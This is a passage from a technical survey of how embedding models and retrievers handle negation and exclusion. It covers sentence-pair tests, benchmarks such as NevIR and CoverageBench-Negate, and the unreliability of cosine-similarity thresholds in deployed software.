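This makes differences in training data or model size an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that dimension is the cause. As Agarwal and colleagues note, ANDOR has two correct products per query, so the polynomial construction ranks it perfectly in five dimensions, as it does LIMIT. The two forms also differ in how much they store, even though the network is the same. Jina's single vector has 2,048 numbers in which to record a product's attributes, while its late-interaction form has 128 for each token, or 12,800 for a description of 100 tokens.

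## Similarity tests on pairs of edited sentences

The theorems allow for a vector that encodes "not", but they don't establish whether trained encoders produce one. This can be checked directly by negating a sentence and measuring how far its vector moves. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars, in which additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" barely affects the meaning, and the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.96 under the SONAR encoder. The similarity between one of these versions and its negation is 0.98, so negation moves the vector less than the rewording does.

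A single cosine is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on the encoder. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared cosines from six encoders with human similarity ratings between 0 and 1. Sentence pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 with one encoder and 0.19 with another. Most tests of negation therefore compare two cosines from the same encoder. They use an original sentence, a paraphrase of it and a foil, which is an edited version with a different meaning. The encoder passes if the original is closer to the paraphrase than to the foil. These tests involve no queries or passages, unlike the minimal pairs in ranking benchmarks such as *NevIR*.

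### Edits made through a meaning graph

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) is designed to control exactly which part of a sentence's meaning changes. It parses the sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose labelled edges show who does what to whom. In the graph for "The snake bites the tiger", the node for biting has one edge to the snake, labelled as the biter, and another to the tiger, labelled as the bitten. A rule edits the graph, and a language model turns the result back into a sentence. Swapping the two animals gives "The tiger bites the snake", and adding a negative-polarity edge to a node negates that node's concept. The other rules replace a concept with its antonym or a more general one ("animal" for "snake"), or delete an outer node, which leaves the sentence less specific.

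A second model then checks whether the new sentence contradicts the original. Li and colleagues kept only the foils that this model labelled as contradictions with more than 90% confidence. Two people who inspected 200 of the results agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. The team then ran 29 embedding models on about 13,000 foils and counted how often a foil was at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was:

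| Edit | Cases in which the foil fooled the model |
|---|---|
| Antonym replacement | 31% |
| Polarity negation | 29% |
| Role swap | 21% |
| Underspecification | 10% |
| More general word | 9% |

The categories are not cleanly separated. One foil changes "The reason for the crash is not known" to "The reason for the crash was known", but it counts as underspecification because it was made by deleting a node, in this case the negation. The generator also introduced unintended errors, such as changing the name of the British minister David Willetts to "David Blankts". Such errors make a foil easier to reject, so the models might fail at higher rates on clean edits.

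The source of the paraphrases is a bigger problem. Some come from PAWS, a dataset of sentences that reuse nearly the same words in a different arrangement, and ChatGPT wrote the others. Li and colleagues measured lexical overlap as the number of distinct words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. The average overlap between an original and its paraphrase was 0.90 in PAWS and 0.40 in the ChatGPT set. Averaged over the 29 models, accuracy was 92% on PAWS and 58% on the ChatGPT set, where guessing would give 50%.

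One of the ChatGPT cases shows why. The original is "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it." The foil inserts "don't" before "need" and has an overlap of 0.91 with the original, while the paraphrase, "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", has an overlap of 0.27. An encoder that tracked only vocabulary would rate the foil as more similar. The komninos model, which averages the vectors of individual words, got 91% on PAWS and 33% on the ChatGPT set. Both scores most likely reflect largely which sentence shares more words with the original, since it is hard to believe that this model handles negation correctly in one dataset but not in the other.

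### The same test with a translation in the middle

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, extended the design to more than 275 languages. They edit only the English sentences, and the text to be matched is a version of the original in another language. In their example from Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland, the encoder has to place "Il miedi crei che la terapia funcziuna" closer to "The doctor believes the treatment works" than to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". Neither English sentence shares many words with the Sursilvan one, so counting shared words does not favor the foil.

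Negation was the easiest of the four edit types in all three datasets that Michail and colleagues built, but among the hardest in *Sentence Smith*. One would expect this if overlap had caused many of the earlier failures, but the filter and the set of models also changed. The new filter was looser. It removed foils that still meant much the same as the original but did not require a contradiction, so more of the subtle cases, such as "bird" for "penguin", stayed in. Some of the models were also much better suited to the new task. LaBSE, a model trained to match translations, chose correctly in only 55% of cases on the ChatGPT paraphrases but averaged 88% on *ALEE*, second among all the models tested. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with more than ten times as many parameters, averaged 80%.

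Retrievers usually index paragraphs, so the results on longer texts matter more for retrieval. Accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs in one dataset and by 16% in another, even though each foil changed only one sentence. Tests on single sentences therefore probably overstate how well an encoder would capture the same edit inside a passage.

### Inserting "not" or an article

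Another solution is to avoid paraphrases. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) made copies of each sentence with one word inserted at a random position, either "not" (or the Dutch "niet") or an article such as "the". Both edits add only one word, so if an encoder's vectors reflect meaning, "not" should move the vector further than an article does.

For each kind of insertion, they plotted the distribution of the copies' cosine similarities to the original. They call these plots Concept Separation Curves and score an encoder by the area the two curves share, from 0 (complete separation) to 1 (identical curves). The Dutch model GroNLP scored 0.02 on short Dutch descriptions of job skills, 0.29 on longer Dutch web text and 0.94 on English web text. LaBSE ranged from 0.20 to 0.56, and MPNet scored about 0.95 or higher on all six datasets.

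A method can get a low score without capturing meaning, though. TF-IDF, a formula that counts words and gives rare ones more weight, separated the curves better than MPNet on every dataset and scored 0.30 on the job skills. It treats "not" and "the" differently only because they are different words with different frequencies. The shared area also doesn't show which copies are closer to the original. With the older model FastText, the copies containing "not" were closer than those containing an article, when they should have been further away.

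MPNet's curves also have an odd second peak near −1, which would mean that adding one word often nearly reversed the vector's direction. Keuren and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to word position. But a retrieval-ready version of MPNet came eighth of 29 in *Sentence Smith*, so the cause may be their version or set-up. Keuren and colleagues also caution that their scores do not indicate how well a model performs on other tasks.

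### Separating wording from meaning

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) argues that the overlap problem affects any test built from reversals and paraphrases as people naturally write them. People negate a sentence by adding or swapping a word or two, and they paraphrase it by replacing most of its words. In Frias's sentences, a natural reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with its original, and a full restatement had an overlap of about 0.06. The sentences that differ in meaning from the original are therefore the ones with similar wording, so an encoder sensitive to wording will appear to get meaning backwards, however much it represents about negation.

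The remedy is a 2×2 design that varies meaning and wording independently, giving four variants of each original sentence. In this invented example, the original is "Store the bulbs in a dry place", and the numbers are each variant's overlap with it.

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | Keep the bulbs in a dry place (0.75) | Protect stored bulbs from moisture (0.09) |
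| Opposite instruction | Store the bulbs in a damp place (0.75) | Expose stored bulbs to moisture (0.09) |

The naive test compares the bottom left cell with the top right, so both meaning and word overlap differ. A fair test compares the two cells within a column, where word overlap is equal and only meaning differs.

Frias built 80 such pairs, ten per cell for each of two tasks: telling whether two hypotheses are the same, and telling whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. The results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means every pair with opposite meanings scored higher than every pair with the same meaning.

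Under the naive pairing, AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 results (nine encoder configurations on two tasks) and never above 0.040. With overlap balanced, the same encoders scored between 0.440 and 0.815, so the apparent inversion came from the way the pairs were chosen. Frias suggests that this artifact may be the source of the popular belief that embeddings cannot represent negation.

Wording still had a very strong influence on cosine similarity. When Frias kept the meaning fixed and compared close with distant wording, cosine separated them with an AUROC of at least 0.975 in every configuration. The encoders differed in how much meaning they also captured. The most direct test compared complete reversals with paraphrases that had the same overlap, about 0.72. The two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 on this test. A single vector can therefore encode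 the difference between an instruction and its opposite, at least in short sentences, which counts against the strongest form of the claim that the vector format itself is to blame. Other encoders stayed near chance, and their training is a plausible cause.

Frias initially found that reversals moved the vectors 2.6 to 10.3 times less than restatements did, in all 180 comparisons. But the reversals had high overlap and the restatements had low overlap. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the vector more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

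The samples are small. With ten pairs per cell, the 0.90 for bge has a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00, and only eight of the 18 matched comparisons were clearly better than chance. One language model wrote all the pairs in the style of short software or clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them. The drop to 0.000 is too consistent to be due to sampling error, but the order of the encoders could easily change with more data.

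The objection undermines the use of *Sentence Smith*'s overall failure rate as a measure of how badly encoders handle meaning. It has less force against the paper's comparison of edit types. All the edit types compete against the same kind of paraphrase, so overlap with the paraphrase cannot easily explain why models failed three times as often on negation as on the substitution of a more general word.

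### Similarity thresholds in working software

Programs that use embeddings often compare two texts and act when their cosine similarity crosses a fixed threshold. Frias audited one such check in a deployed system, where software rewrites instructions for an AI agent. The check is meant to catch rewrites that change the meaning, and it flags any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.60.

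The check flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and none of 15 faithful rewrites. The lowest cosine similarity among the 56 was 0.83, far above the threshold. One of the 56 replaced "Withhold the study drug" with "Administer the study drug" for participants reporting chest tightness, and had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

A stricter threshold would not have helped much. The harmful rewrites had cosines of 0.83 to nearly 1 and the faithful ones 0.87 to 0.99, so the ranges overlap almost completely. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on harmful and faithful rewrites, stayed below 0.58 even when Frias chose the best threshold using the test data. The AUROC for negation was about 0.44, slightly below chance. It was lower still for edits that leave more of the sentence intact than negation does. Weakening "must" to "should" scored 0.000 on one set of rewrites and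 0.125 on the other, and changed quantities did almost as badly.

Frias also tested two components from popular toolkits for building language-model applications, using their default thresholds. An answer grader in LlamaIndex accepts an answer when its cosine with a reference answer is at least 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, and right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. A redundancy filter in LangChain treats texts with a cosine of at least 0.95 as duplicates. In 20% to 90% of cases, it discarded a document that disagreed with the one it kept. In a RAG system, such a filter could remove the only passage that contradicts the others before any of them reach the language model. These tests used Frias's own sentences, however, and wrong answers in live applications may look less like right ones.

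Thresholds are unreliable partly because encoders put their cosines on different scales. On Tacheny's 1,379 test pairs, a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% with one encoder and 84.5% with another, while people rated 24.5% of them that similar. Tacheny fitted an increasing function for each encoder to convert its cosines to the human scale. After the conversion, 79% to 86% of the pairs accepted at 0.8 were similar by human rating, depending on the encoder, compared with 29% to 73% before. But an increasing function never changes the order of two pairs, so a negated sentence that has a higher cosine than a paraphrase will still score higher after the conversion.

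Frias tested more ambitious repairs on separately written sentences. Switching to a better encoder left balanced accuracy at 0.43. A formula that combined cosine similarity and lexical overlap scored 0.75 on the first set of rewrites but 0.53 on the second, although Frias had recorded a prediction that it would pass. It failed because the link between wording and meaning is not stable. Faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 in one set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the other.

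### From sentence pairs to retrieval

In retrieval, a good passage is seldom a paraphrase of the query. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that a model trained to put paraphrases close together will not necessarily put a question close to its answer. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) distinguishes searches for relevant content from matching tasks, in which a candidate must express the same proposition. Sentence-pair tests measure how well a model does the matching. In a search for relevant content, high similarity between a statement and its negation can be an advantage, because someone who asks whether tulips grow in sand will want the passage stating that they do not.

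*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa et al., 2025) studied a real search task, finding existing fact-checks for claims that circulate on social media. A negated claim still needs the same fact-check as the original. The researchers negated claims such as "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and measured mean average precision, which is higher when the correct fact-checks rank near the top. On one dataset, a single negation lowered the score of sentence-t5-large by 27.2 points but raised that of the smaller all-MiniLM-L12-v2 by 3.5.

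The order was reversed in *Sentence Smith*, where sentence-t5-large was the best of the 29 models, with 82% accuracy on the ChatGPT paraphrases, and all-MiniLM-L12-v2 got 56%. Magomere and colleagues suggest that sentence-t5-large is so sensitive to negation because it was trained with contradictory sentences as hard negatives. This sensitivity helps in *Sentence Smith* but hurts in the other test, so a score on sentence pairs is not a general measure of a retriever's quality.

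Exclusion queries make a more specific demand. Adding "other than tulips" has to move the query vector in the right direction, and a pair test measures only how far it moves. The distance does set a limit on what can happen to the ranking. Let *q* and *q*′ be the vectors of a query without and with the exclusion, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be two passage vectors, all of length 1. The first passage's lead over the second changes by

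$$(q'-q)\cdot(p_1-p_2)\le\|q'-q\|\,\|p_1-p_2\|$$

If the two queries have a cosine of 0.98, their vectors are 0.2 apart. Two passages with a cosine of 0.9 are about 0.45 apart, so switching queries can change the difference between their scores by at most 0.09. A tulip passage that scored 0.05 higher than a daffodil passage could therefore fall behind it, but a lead of 0.15 would be too large to reverse. A retriever can thus still rank passages correctly for both a query and its reversal when the two queries have a cosine of 0.98, as long as the passages' scores are close.

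Ranking tests can show whether the differences between an encoder's embeddings of a sentence and its negation change what it retrieves. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) measures both text similarity and ranking in two models, CLAP and WAVE-7B, that match written descriptions to audio recordings. In text, a negated query was at least as close to its affirmative counterpart as to a paraphrase, though shared words may explain this. Shared words are less of a concern in the ranking test, because the recordings have no written words in common with the query. The margins by which queries favored one recording over another were strongly correlated between negated and affirmative versions, at 0.76 for CLAP and 0.94 for WAVE-7B. Negation weakened the preference for the unwanted sound but did not reverse it.

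## Ranking tests with edited queries and passages

The audio experiment checked whether negating a query changes which recording ranks first. *NevIR* applies the same idea to text. Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme built this benchmark from CondaQA, a reading-comprehension dataset that pairs natural paragraphs containing a negation with versions in which people removed the negation or changed its scope. The two versions average about 115 words and typically differ in five to ten of them.

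In one pair, both passages describe how steel replaced nickel in coins. In the original passage, this happened everywhere "except in the United States and Canada". In the edited version, it happened "throughout the United States, Canada, and elsewhere in the Americas". For each passage, crowdworkers wrote a query that the other passage does not answer. For this pair, they wrote "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?" and the same question without the negation. The benchmark uses pairwise accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the two passages are ranked in the right order for both queries. Random ranking scores 25%.

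In trial runs, the workers tended to reuse words that appeared in only one of the two passages, so the team banned such words from the queries. This makes word matching almost useless, and TF-IDF got only 2% of the pairs right. Because that score results from the test's design, it is little evidence of how well word matching works on real queries.

### Scores by type of model

Van den Elsen and colleagues reran nearly all the models from the 2023 benchmark, got almost the same scores and added newer models. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each type of model ranked correctly.

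| Type of model | Models tested in 2023 | Models added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (TF-IDF) | 2.0% | – |
| Learned sparse retriever | 8.0–8.7% | 9.9% |
| Embedding retriever | 6.8–11.1% | 6.8–39.0% |
| Late-interaction retriever | 13.0–19.7% | – |
| Cross-encoder | 22.4–50.6% | 31.6–65.2% |
| Language model ranking a list | – | 11.4–77.3% |

In 2023, only some cross-encoders beat random ranking. Among the newer embedding retrievers, only GritLM beat it, at 39.0%. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large came close to random, at 22.6%.

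Two comparisons hold the underlying language model fixed. RepLlama and RankLlama are both Llama 2 models fine-tuned on MS MARCO. RepLlama, which produces one vector per text, scored 13.0%, while RankLlama, which reads the query and passage together, scored 31.6%, which supports the architectural explanation. But GritLM and one version of Promptriever, both embedding retrievers built on Mistral 7B, scored 39.0% and 19.7%, so a change in training can matter as much as a change in architecture. GritLM was also trained to generate text, and van den Elsen and colleagues suggest this may have helped, but they did not test it.

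Model size alone explains little of the difference in scores. The best cross-encoder, from the company Jina, has 278 million parameters and beat the seven-billion-parameter RankLlama by more than 30 points. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that the Jina model's unpublished training data contains more or better examples of negation.

The top score, 77.3%, came from o3-mini, a language model that reasons before it answers. In *Rank1*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained smaller re-rankers to do the same, writing out their reasoning about one passage at a time. These models scored 65.1% to 70.1%, depending on size. Their training queries and passages came only from MS MARCO, which contains very little negation. RankLlama was trained on the same dataset without reasoning, and even its 13-billion-parameter version scored only 43.2%. Some of the gap may come from the reasoning re-rankers'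 newer base model, Qwen 2.5. Still, a model that can compare a query with a passage step by step seems to need few examples of negation in its retrieval training.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores, especially those for language models, are a poor guide to what current models can do. Some of the remaining errors involve more than negation. For example, both GPT-4o and o3-mini failed on a pair where the query is about whether an event was officially organised, while the passages differ in whether they mention formal or informal exhibitions.

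### Responses that are too weak to change the ranking

A retriever can score far below 25% even if it responds to every negation in the right direction. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the vectors of the two queries, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the vectors of the passages that answer them. The first passage's lead over the second is then

$$q_1\cdot(p_1-p_2)=b+r,\qquad q_2\cdot(p_1-p_2)=b-r$$

where

$$b=\frac{q_1+q_2}{2}\cdot(p_1-p_2),\qquad r=\frac{q_1-q_2}{2}\cdot(p_1-p_2)$$

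The bias *b* is the part of the lead that both queries share, perhaps because one passage is slightly more on topic. The response *r* is the part that depends on the difference between the queries. The retriever gets the pair right only if *r* is larger than the absolute value of *b*. If *b* is 0.03 and *r* is 0.02, the first passage leads by 0.05 for its own query and by 0.01 for the other. The negation shrinks its lead, as it should, but the pair counts as a failure because the first passage still ranks first for both queries.

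Newer retrievers mostly fail in this way. *NSFL* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust retrieval scores for logical queries, reports that the embedding model BGE-Large got 61.1% of individual queries right, but got both queries right in only 25.6% of pairs. It follows that BGE-Large ranked the same passage first for both queries in 71% of pairs and got both wrong in only 3%. When its ranking changed between the two queries, the change was correct almost nine times out of ten. Some older models did much worse. RocketQA, an embedding retriever in the 2023 benchmark, got both queries wrong in roughly 20% of cases and both right in fewer than 10%.

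*NSFL* also tests a way to strengthen the response. It doubles each passage's score for the negated query and subtracts the passage's score for the other query. This changes the lead from *b* − *r* to *b* − 3*r*, tripling the response and leaving the bias unchanged. BGE-Large's success rate rose from 25.6% of pairs to 50.8%, and that of another embedding model, E5-base-v2, rose from 19.1% to 43.8%. The formula makes the test somewhat easier, since random scores drawn from a normal distribution would succeed 32% of the time instead of 25%, but both models gained much more than those 7 percentage points.

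A real user types only one query, so a search engine would have to generate the opposite query before it could use the formula. Still, the experiment shows that single vectors from ordinary encoders contain usable information about negation that the plain ranking doesn't use. Results from Frias's matched sentence pairs also suggested this.

Late-interaction models such as ColBERT have a different weakness. NevIR examined which passage token ColBERT matched to each query token. In the sampled examples, no query token's best match was a negation word, so negation words in the passage added nothing directly to the score. They could still affect it indirectly, because each token's vector also depends on the words around it.

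### How reliable the labels are

The NevIR team had three people rank ten of the pairs, and all three got every pair right, but ten pairs is a small sample for a human score of 100%. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable human review of 76 NevIR queries. The review found 19 ties, in which neither passage was the better answer, and left four cases unresolved. Of the 52 clear preferences that could be compared with the official labels, 47 matched. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, a perfect reader would score well below 100%, and the best re-rankers may be closer to the highest achievable score than they appear.

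NevIR also covers some kinds of negation much better than others. Petcu and colleagues had a language model sort its 225 validation pairs by type. The model classified 79 pairs as negation by words such as "not" and "no", 54 as negation by prefixes and suffixes such as "un-", and 44 as negation by verbs such as "refuse". It found no negation in 31 pairs. The remaining 17 covered all other types, including exclusions such as "besides". The model was about 87% accurate on examples with known types, so these counts are approximate. Even so, a NevIR score is very weak evidence of how a retriever would handle exclusions such as "other than tulips".

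To cover the missing types, Petcu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to generate two new sets of about 1,500 pairs each. Retrievers did significantly worse on exclusion than on the other types. This is direct evidence about queries like the tulip one, but it is weakened by the labels, since human annotators got only about 66% of the new pairs right and disagreed most about exclusions. Some of the retrievers' apparent failures may therefore be due to flaws in the generated examples.

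Late-interaction models did well on these synthetic pairs despite scoring below chance on NevIR. A likely reason is the wording of the passages. In one of the two sets, GPT-4o-mini wrote the second passage from scratch to answer the opposite query, and it could reuse distinctive words from that query. Such words could help a model match the passage to its query, and NevIR bans them.

### Queries with distracting content

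Another test changes the query and leaves the passages alone. *Logic-Oriented Retriever Enhancement via Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a training method called LORE, uses a language model to rewrite queries to include material from irrelevant passages. The rewritten query keeps the original meaning, so the correct passages stay the same, and the passages that supplied the extra material become distractors.

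In this report's example, the method might change "What flowers grow in the Netherlands?" to "Tulips reached Europe from Turkey, but what flowers grow in the Netherlands?" A passage on the history of tulips in Turkey would then be a distractor.

The table gives results for two encoders before any LORE training. HotpotQA and MuSiQue are sets of questions whose answers require facts from several passages. Each figure is the percentage of the correct passages, or of the distractors, that appeared in the top three.

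| Encoder and dataset | Correct passages, original query | Correct passages, rewritten query | Distractors, rewritten query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, HotpotQA | 56.4% | 33.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, MuSiQue | 59.1% | 39.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, MS MARCO | 62.6% | 47.0% | 84.3% |
| BGE-M3, HotpotQA | 64.7% | 40.0% | 71.8% |
| BGE-M3, MuSiQue | 60.1% | 42.3% | 84.1% |
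| BGE-M3, MS MARCO | 68.1% | 49.0% | 84.0% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the drop as difficulty with "complex logical expressions". But their rewrites use eight relations from Rhetorical Structure Theory, a linguistic account of how parts of a text relate to each other, rather than "and", "or" and "not" as operations on sets. The relations include contrast, cause, sequence and explanation. The added material sets no new condition, so ranking a distractor high does not violate any condition in the query.

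A simpler explanation is that the added material pulls the query vector towards the distractors. Suppose the vectors for the original question and the aside about Turkish tulips are at right angles, and the encoder weights them equally. The query vector then has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A passage that answers the question and one that matches only the aside would tie, whatever word joins the two halves of the query.

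The results at a lower cutoff fit this explanation. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on HotpotQA, rewriting the queries lowered recall by 22.6 percentage points in the top three but only 11.4 in the top ten. Many of the correct passages had therefore moved down only a few places, behind the distractors, and a re-ranker could still move them back up.

On MS MARCO, recall in the top ten barely moved, from 96.75% to 96.70%, but both encoders and every retrained version of them got exactly these two figures. Most likely, each query came with only about ten candidate passages, so nearly all of them would make the top ten in any order. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the encoder withstood the distraction.

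The experiment does bear on exclusion, because the tulip query also mentions something the user does not want. It shows that mentioning a topic can be enough to attract passages about it. A control that adds the same material with a different connecting word would be needed to test whether the encoder also misrepresents the relation between the parts of the query. If "as well as tulips" and "other than tulips" produced the same ranking, the encoder would be failing to capture that relation. Without that control, the drop is best understood as distraction by overlapping content.

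### Passages edited to reverse a claim

Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, edited the passages but not the queries. Their benchmark, CoverageBench-Negate, has 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents, far more than NevIR. It is based on broad topics, each with a list of "nuggets", small claims that a complete answer should include.

For each nugget, the language model Llama 3.3 wrote a contradictory one. It then found the part of a supporting document that stated the original claim and rewrote only that part. In one document, it changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that the count "often remains elevated". A retriever then scored both versions of the document for the same topic.

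The researchers grouped the pairs by how much of the document's text had changed. The table shows how often each retriever gave the original the higher score.

| Retriever | Under 2% of text changed | Over 25% changed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 83.9% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 58.1% | 60.5% | 56.0% |
| Jina embeddings v5 | 56.3% | 55.2% | 52.2% |

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 distinguishes original from edited evidence much better than the two embedding retrievers. Showing that BM25 also handles negation better would require queries that specify which version of the claim is wanted.

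Abrishamchian and colleagues took their topics unchanged from *CoverageBench*, which describes them as report requests, open-ended questions and the overall subjects of conversations (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026). Someone who requests a report on infections in children would want to know whether blood counts return to normal or stay high. Either document helps, so neither should rank first. The benchmark's own scoring is consistent with this, because it adds the contradictory nuggets to the list of claims that good search results should cover. For such a topic, a retriever that responded only to relevance would favor the original about 50% of the time, which is close to what the embedding retrievers did.

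BM25's preference for the original can arise without any sensitivity to meaning. Apart from a weight for the word's rarity, a query word that occurs *f* times in a document of length *ℓ* contributes

$$\frac{f\,(k+1)}{f+k\left(1-c+c\,\ell/\bar{\ell}\right)}$$

to the document's score, where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length and *k* and *c* are constants. If an edit inserts "not" into a 100-word document of average length, and the word is not in the query, the only change is that *ℓ* rises to 101. At common settings, this lowers the contribution of a word that occurs once by 0.2% to 0.4%. The drop is tiny, but it always goes in the same direction, and the test counts which score is higher, no matter by how much. Edits can also remove words that happen to match the topic.

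This would explain why BM25's preference weakens as edits grow. A larger rewrite adds and removes many words, and some of the added words will match the topic. If BM25 were detecting reversed claims, larger edits should not make the task harder. Its strong result here and TF-IDF's 2% on NevIR both depend on whether the changed words affect the score. They do in this test, but NevIR's designers kept such words out of the queries.

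The comparison between retrievers is also uneven, because it includes only pairs in which both documents made a retriever's top 1,000. This left 28,952 pairs for BM25 and 47,054 for Qwen3. Some of the edits are imperfect too. Two people checked 120 pairs, and one judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of them, while the other judged so in 58%.

Abrishamchian and colleagues built the benchmark for a different purpose, to test whether retrievers based on language models favor claims that match what those models learned in pre-training. The embedding retrievers' scores of 52% and 56% show little sign of this. However, the researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the edited claims contradict what the models had learned.

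They also measured what share of a topic's nuggets the top 20 results covered. After they added the edited documents and contradictory nuggets, this share fell by 21% for BM25 and by 23% to 24% for the embedding retrievers, relative to their original scores. Part of the drop occurred because the number of nuggets had nearly doubled while the number of results stayed at 20.

Researchers could use the benchmark to test negation properly by using the nuggets as queries, though they would need to control for shared wording. The original nugget should retrieve the original document and its contradiction should retrieve the edited one, so each query in a pair would have a right answer, as in NevIR.

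### The rest of the ranked list

A test that compares only two passages cannot show whether either of them would reach the user. Bian and colleagues therefore ranked the NevIR passages among other candidates. They placed 2,081 passages in one collection and retrieved candidates for each query with an embedding retriever, a learned sparse retriever and BM25. They then compared several ways of ordering the same candidates:

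| Ranking method | Pairs ranked correctly | Mean reciprocal rank of the correct passage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the three retrievers' scores | 10.8% | 0.576 |
| Ranker trained only on NevIR pairs | 21.2% | 0.306 |
| BGE re-ranker on the top 20 | 43.4% | 0.740 |
| Qwen3-14B re-ranker on the top 20 | 59.0% | 0.751 |

The ranker trained on pairs ordered twice as many of them correctly as the weighted sum did, but it was much worse for search. It placed the correct passage at rank 92 on average and the other passage in the pair at rank 107, while the weighted sum placed both at about rank 4. The ranker used features such as the three retrievers' scores and ranks, and it had learned only to put one passage of each pair above the other. Someone who evaluated the two systems only on pairs would have chosen the one that was worse for search.

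The two re-rankers improved both measures. The BGE model's 43.4% is almost the same as the 43.5% that van den Elsen and colleagues measured for it on isolated pairs. This is expected, because the model scores each passage without seeing the others.

Qwen3-14B graded each passage from 0 to 4 for how well it met the query's conditions. In 27% of cases it gave both passages of a pair the same grade, usually the maximum, and the weighted sum decided the order. When the grades differed, the correct passage had the higher one 92% of the time. Most of this re-ranker's errors therefore came from ties. Human reviewers had called a similar share of cases ties (19 of 76), so some of these errors may be faults in the benchmark. However, the two figures come from different queries, and Bian and colleagues did not check whether people would call the same pairs ties.

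The weighted sum put both passages in the top ten for 93% of queries. A RAG system that passes the top ten to a language model would therefore rarely leave the correct passage out of the prompt, even if it ranked the two in the wrong order.

NevIR is a favorable test for retrievers because each query has only one designated near-copy competing with the correct passage. In a collection with hundreds of passages about Dutch tulips, the same small bias could rank dozens of them above the one about daffodils.

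## Benchmarks of queries with and, or and not

A benchmark for retrieval over a whole collection needs a set of logical queries and a list of the documents that satisfy each one. Separate teams built four such benchmarks, QUEST, ExcluIR, BoolQuestions and ComLQ, between 2023 and 2025. Most of the retrievers in their original tests are now dated, but a 2026 study ran newer ones on QUEST and added a more artificial test, LIMIT+.

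### Where the queries and correct answers come from

Malaviya and colleagues built QUEST from Wikipedia's categories, which are sets of entities. For "Indian sport films that are not about cricket", the correct set is one category minus another. Crowdworkers rewrote the combined category names as natural queries, and other workers rejected about 11% of these because they were unnatural, clumsy or had a different meaning. For films and books, workers also compared each entity with its Wikipedia page and removed about 24% of the matches as irrelevant. The retrievers get the page text but not the category labels.

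Zhang and colleagues built ExcluIR from pairs of related documents in HotpotQA. ChatGPT wrote a query relevant to both documents, then revised it to exclude one of them. Seventeen workers corrected or discarded the results, which left 3,452 queries. One query is for a film starring Paul Walker "other than Christmas-themed drama film 'Noel'". A retriever should return Walker's biography and leave out the page about *Noel*.

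Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the roughly 2,400 questions in BoolQuestions. They gave it two or three passages on the same topic and had it write a broad question that any of them could answer. For "not" questions, GPT-4 changed the broad question to exclude the subject of one passage, as in "What causes upper abdomen pain but is unrelated to liver issues?" A passage on heartburn is correct for this question, and a passage on swelling of the liver is a violating passage. For "and" questions, GPT-4 narrowed the broad question until only one passage answered it. For "or" questions, it joined two specific questions.

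*ComLQ* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) added queries that require finding one entity in order to reach another. One query is about actors who are not American and who starred in a film directed by Steven Spielberg. GPT-4o wrote the queries from Wikipedia passages, following 14 logical patterns, and three annotators checked them. The benchmark has 2,909 queries and 11,251 passages.

All of these methods leave gaps in the labels. Wikipedia's categories are incomplete. Malaviya and colleagues reviewed a sample of results that their system had accepted but the labels counted as wrong, and 28.8% were relevant. BoolQuestions marks only one or two passages per question as correct, although a large web collection must contain many other passages on the causes of abdominal pain. Missing labels probably affect "not" questions most, because these start from a broad question with many possible answers.

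An example from ComLQ shows how hard exclusions are to label. The retriever InteR favored a passage about the film *Bridge of Spies* that mentions the American actor Tom Hanks. Xu and colleagues count this as an error, but the passage also names Hanks's British co-star, Mark Rylance, so it contains a correct answer.

### What the first tests found

The best system in the QUEST paper used an embedding retriever to fetch 100 candidate entities and a second model to accept or reject each one. Malaviya and colleagues trained both models on QUEST's training queries and scored the accepted set by F1, which combines the share of accepted entities that are correct with the share of correct entities that the system accepted.

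| Query pattern | F1 |
|---|---|
| A | 0.274 |
| A or B | 0.282 |
| A or B or C | 0.287 |
| A but not B | 0.193 |
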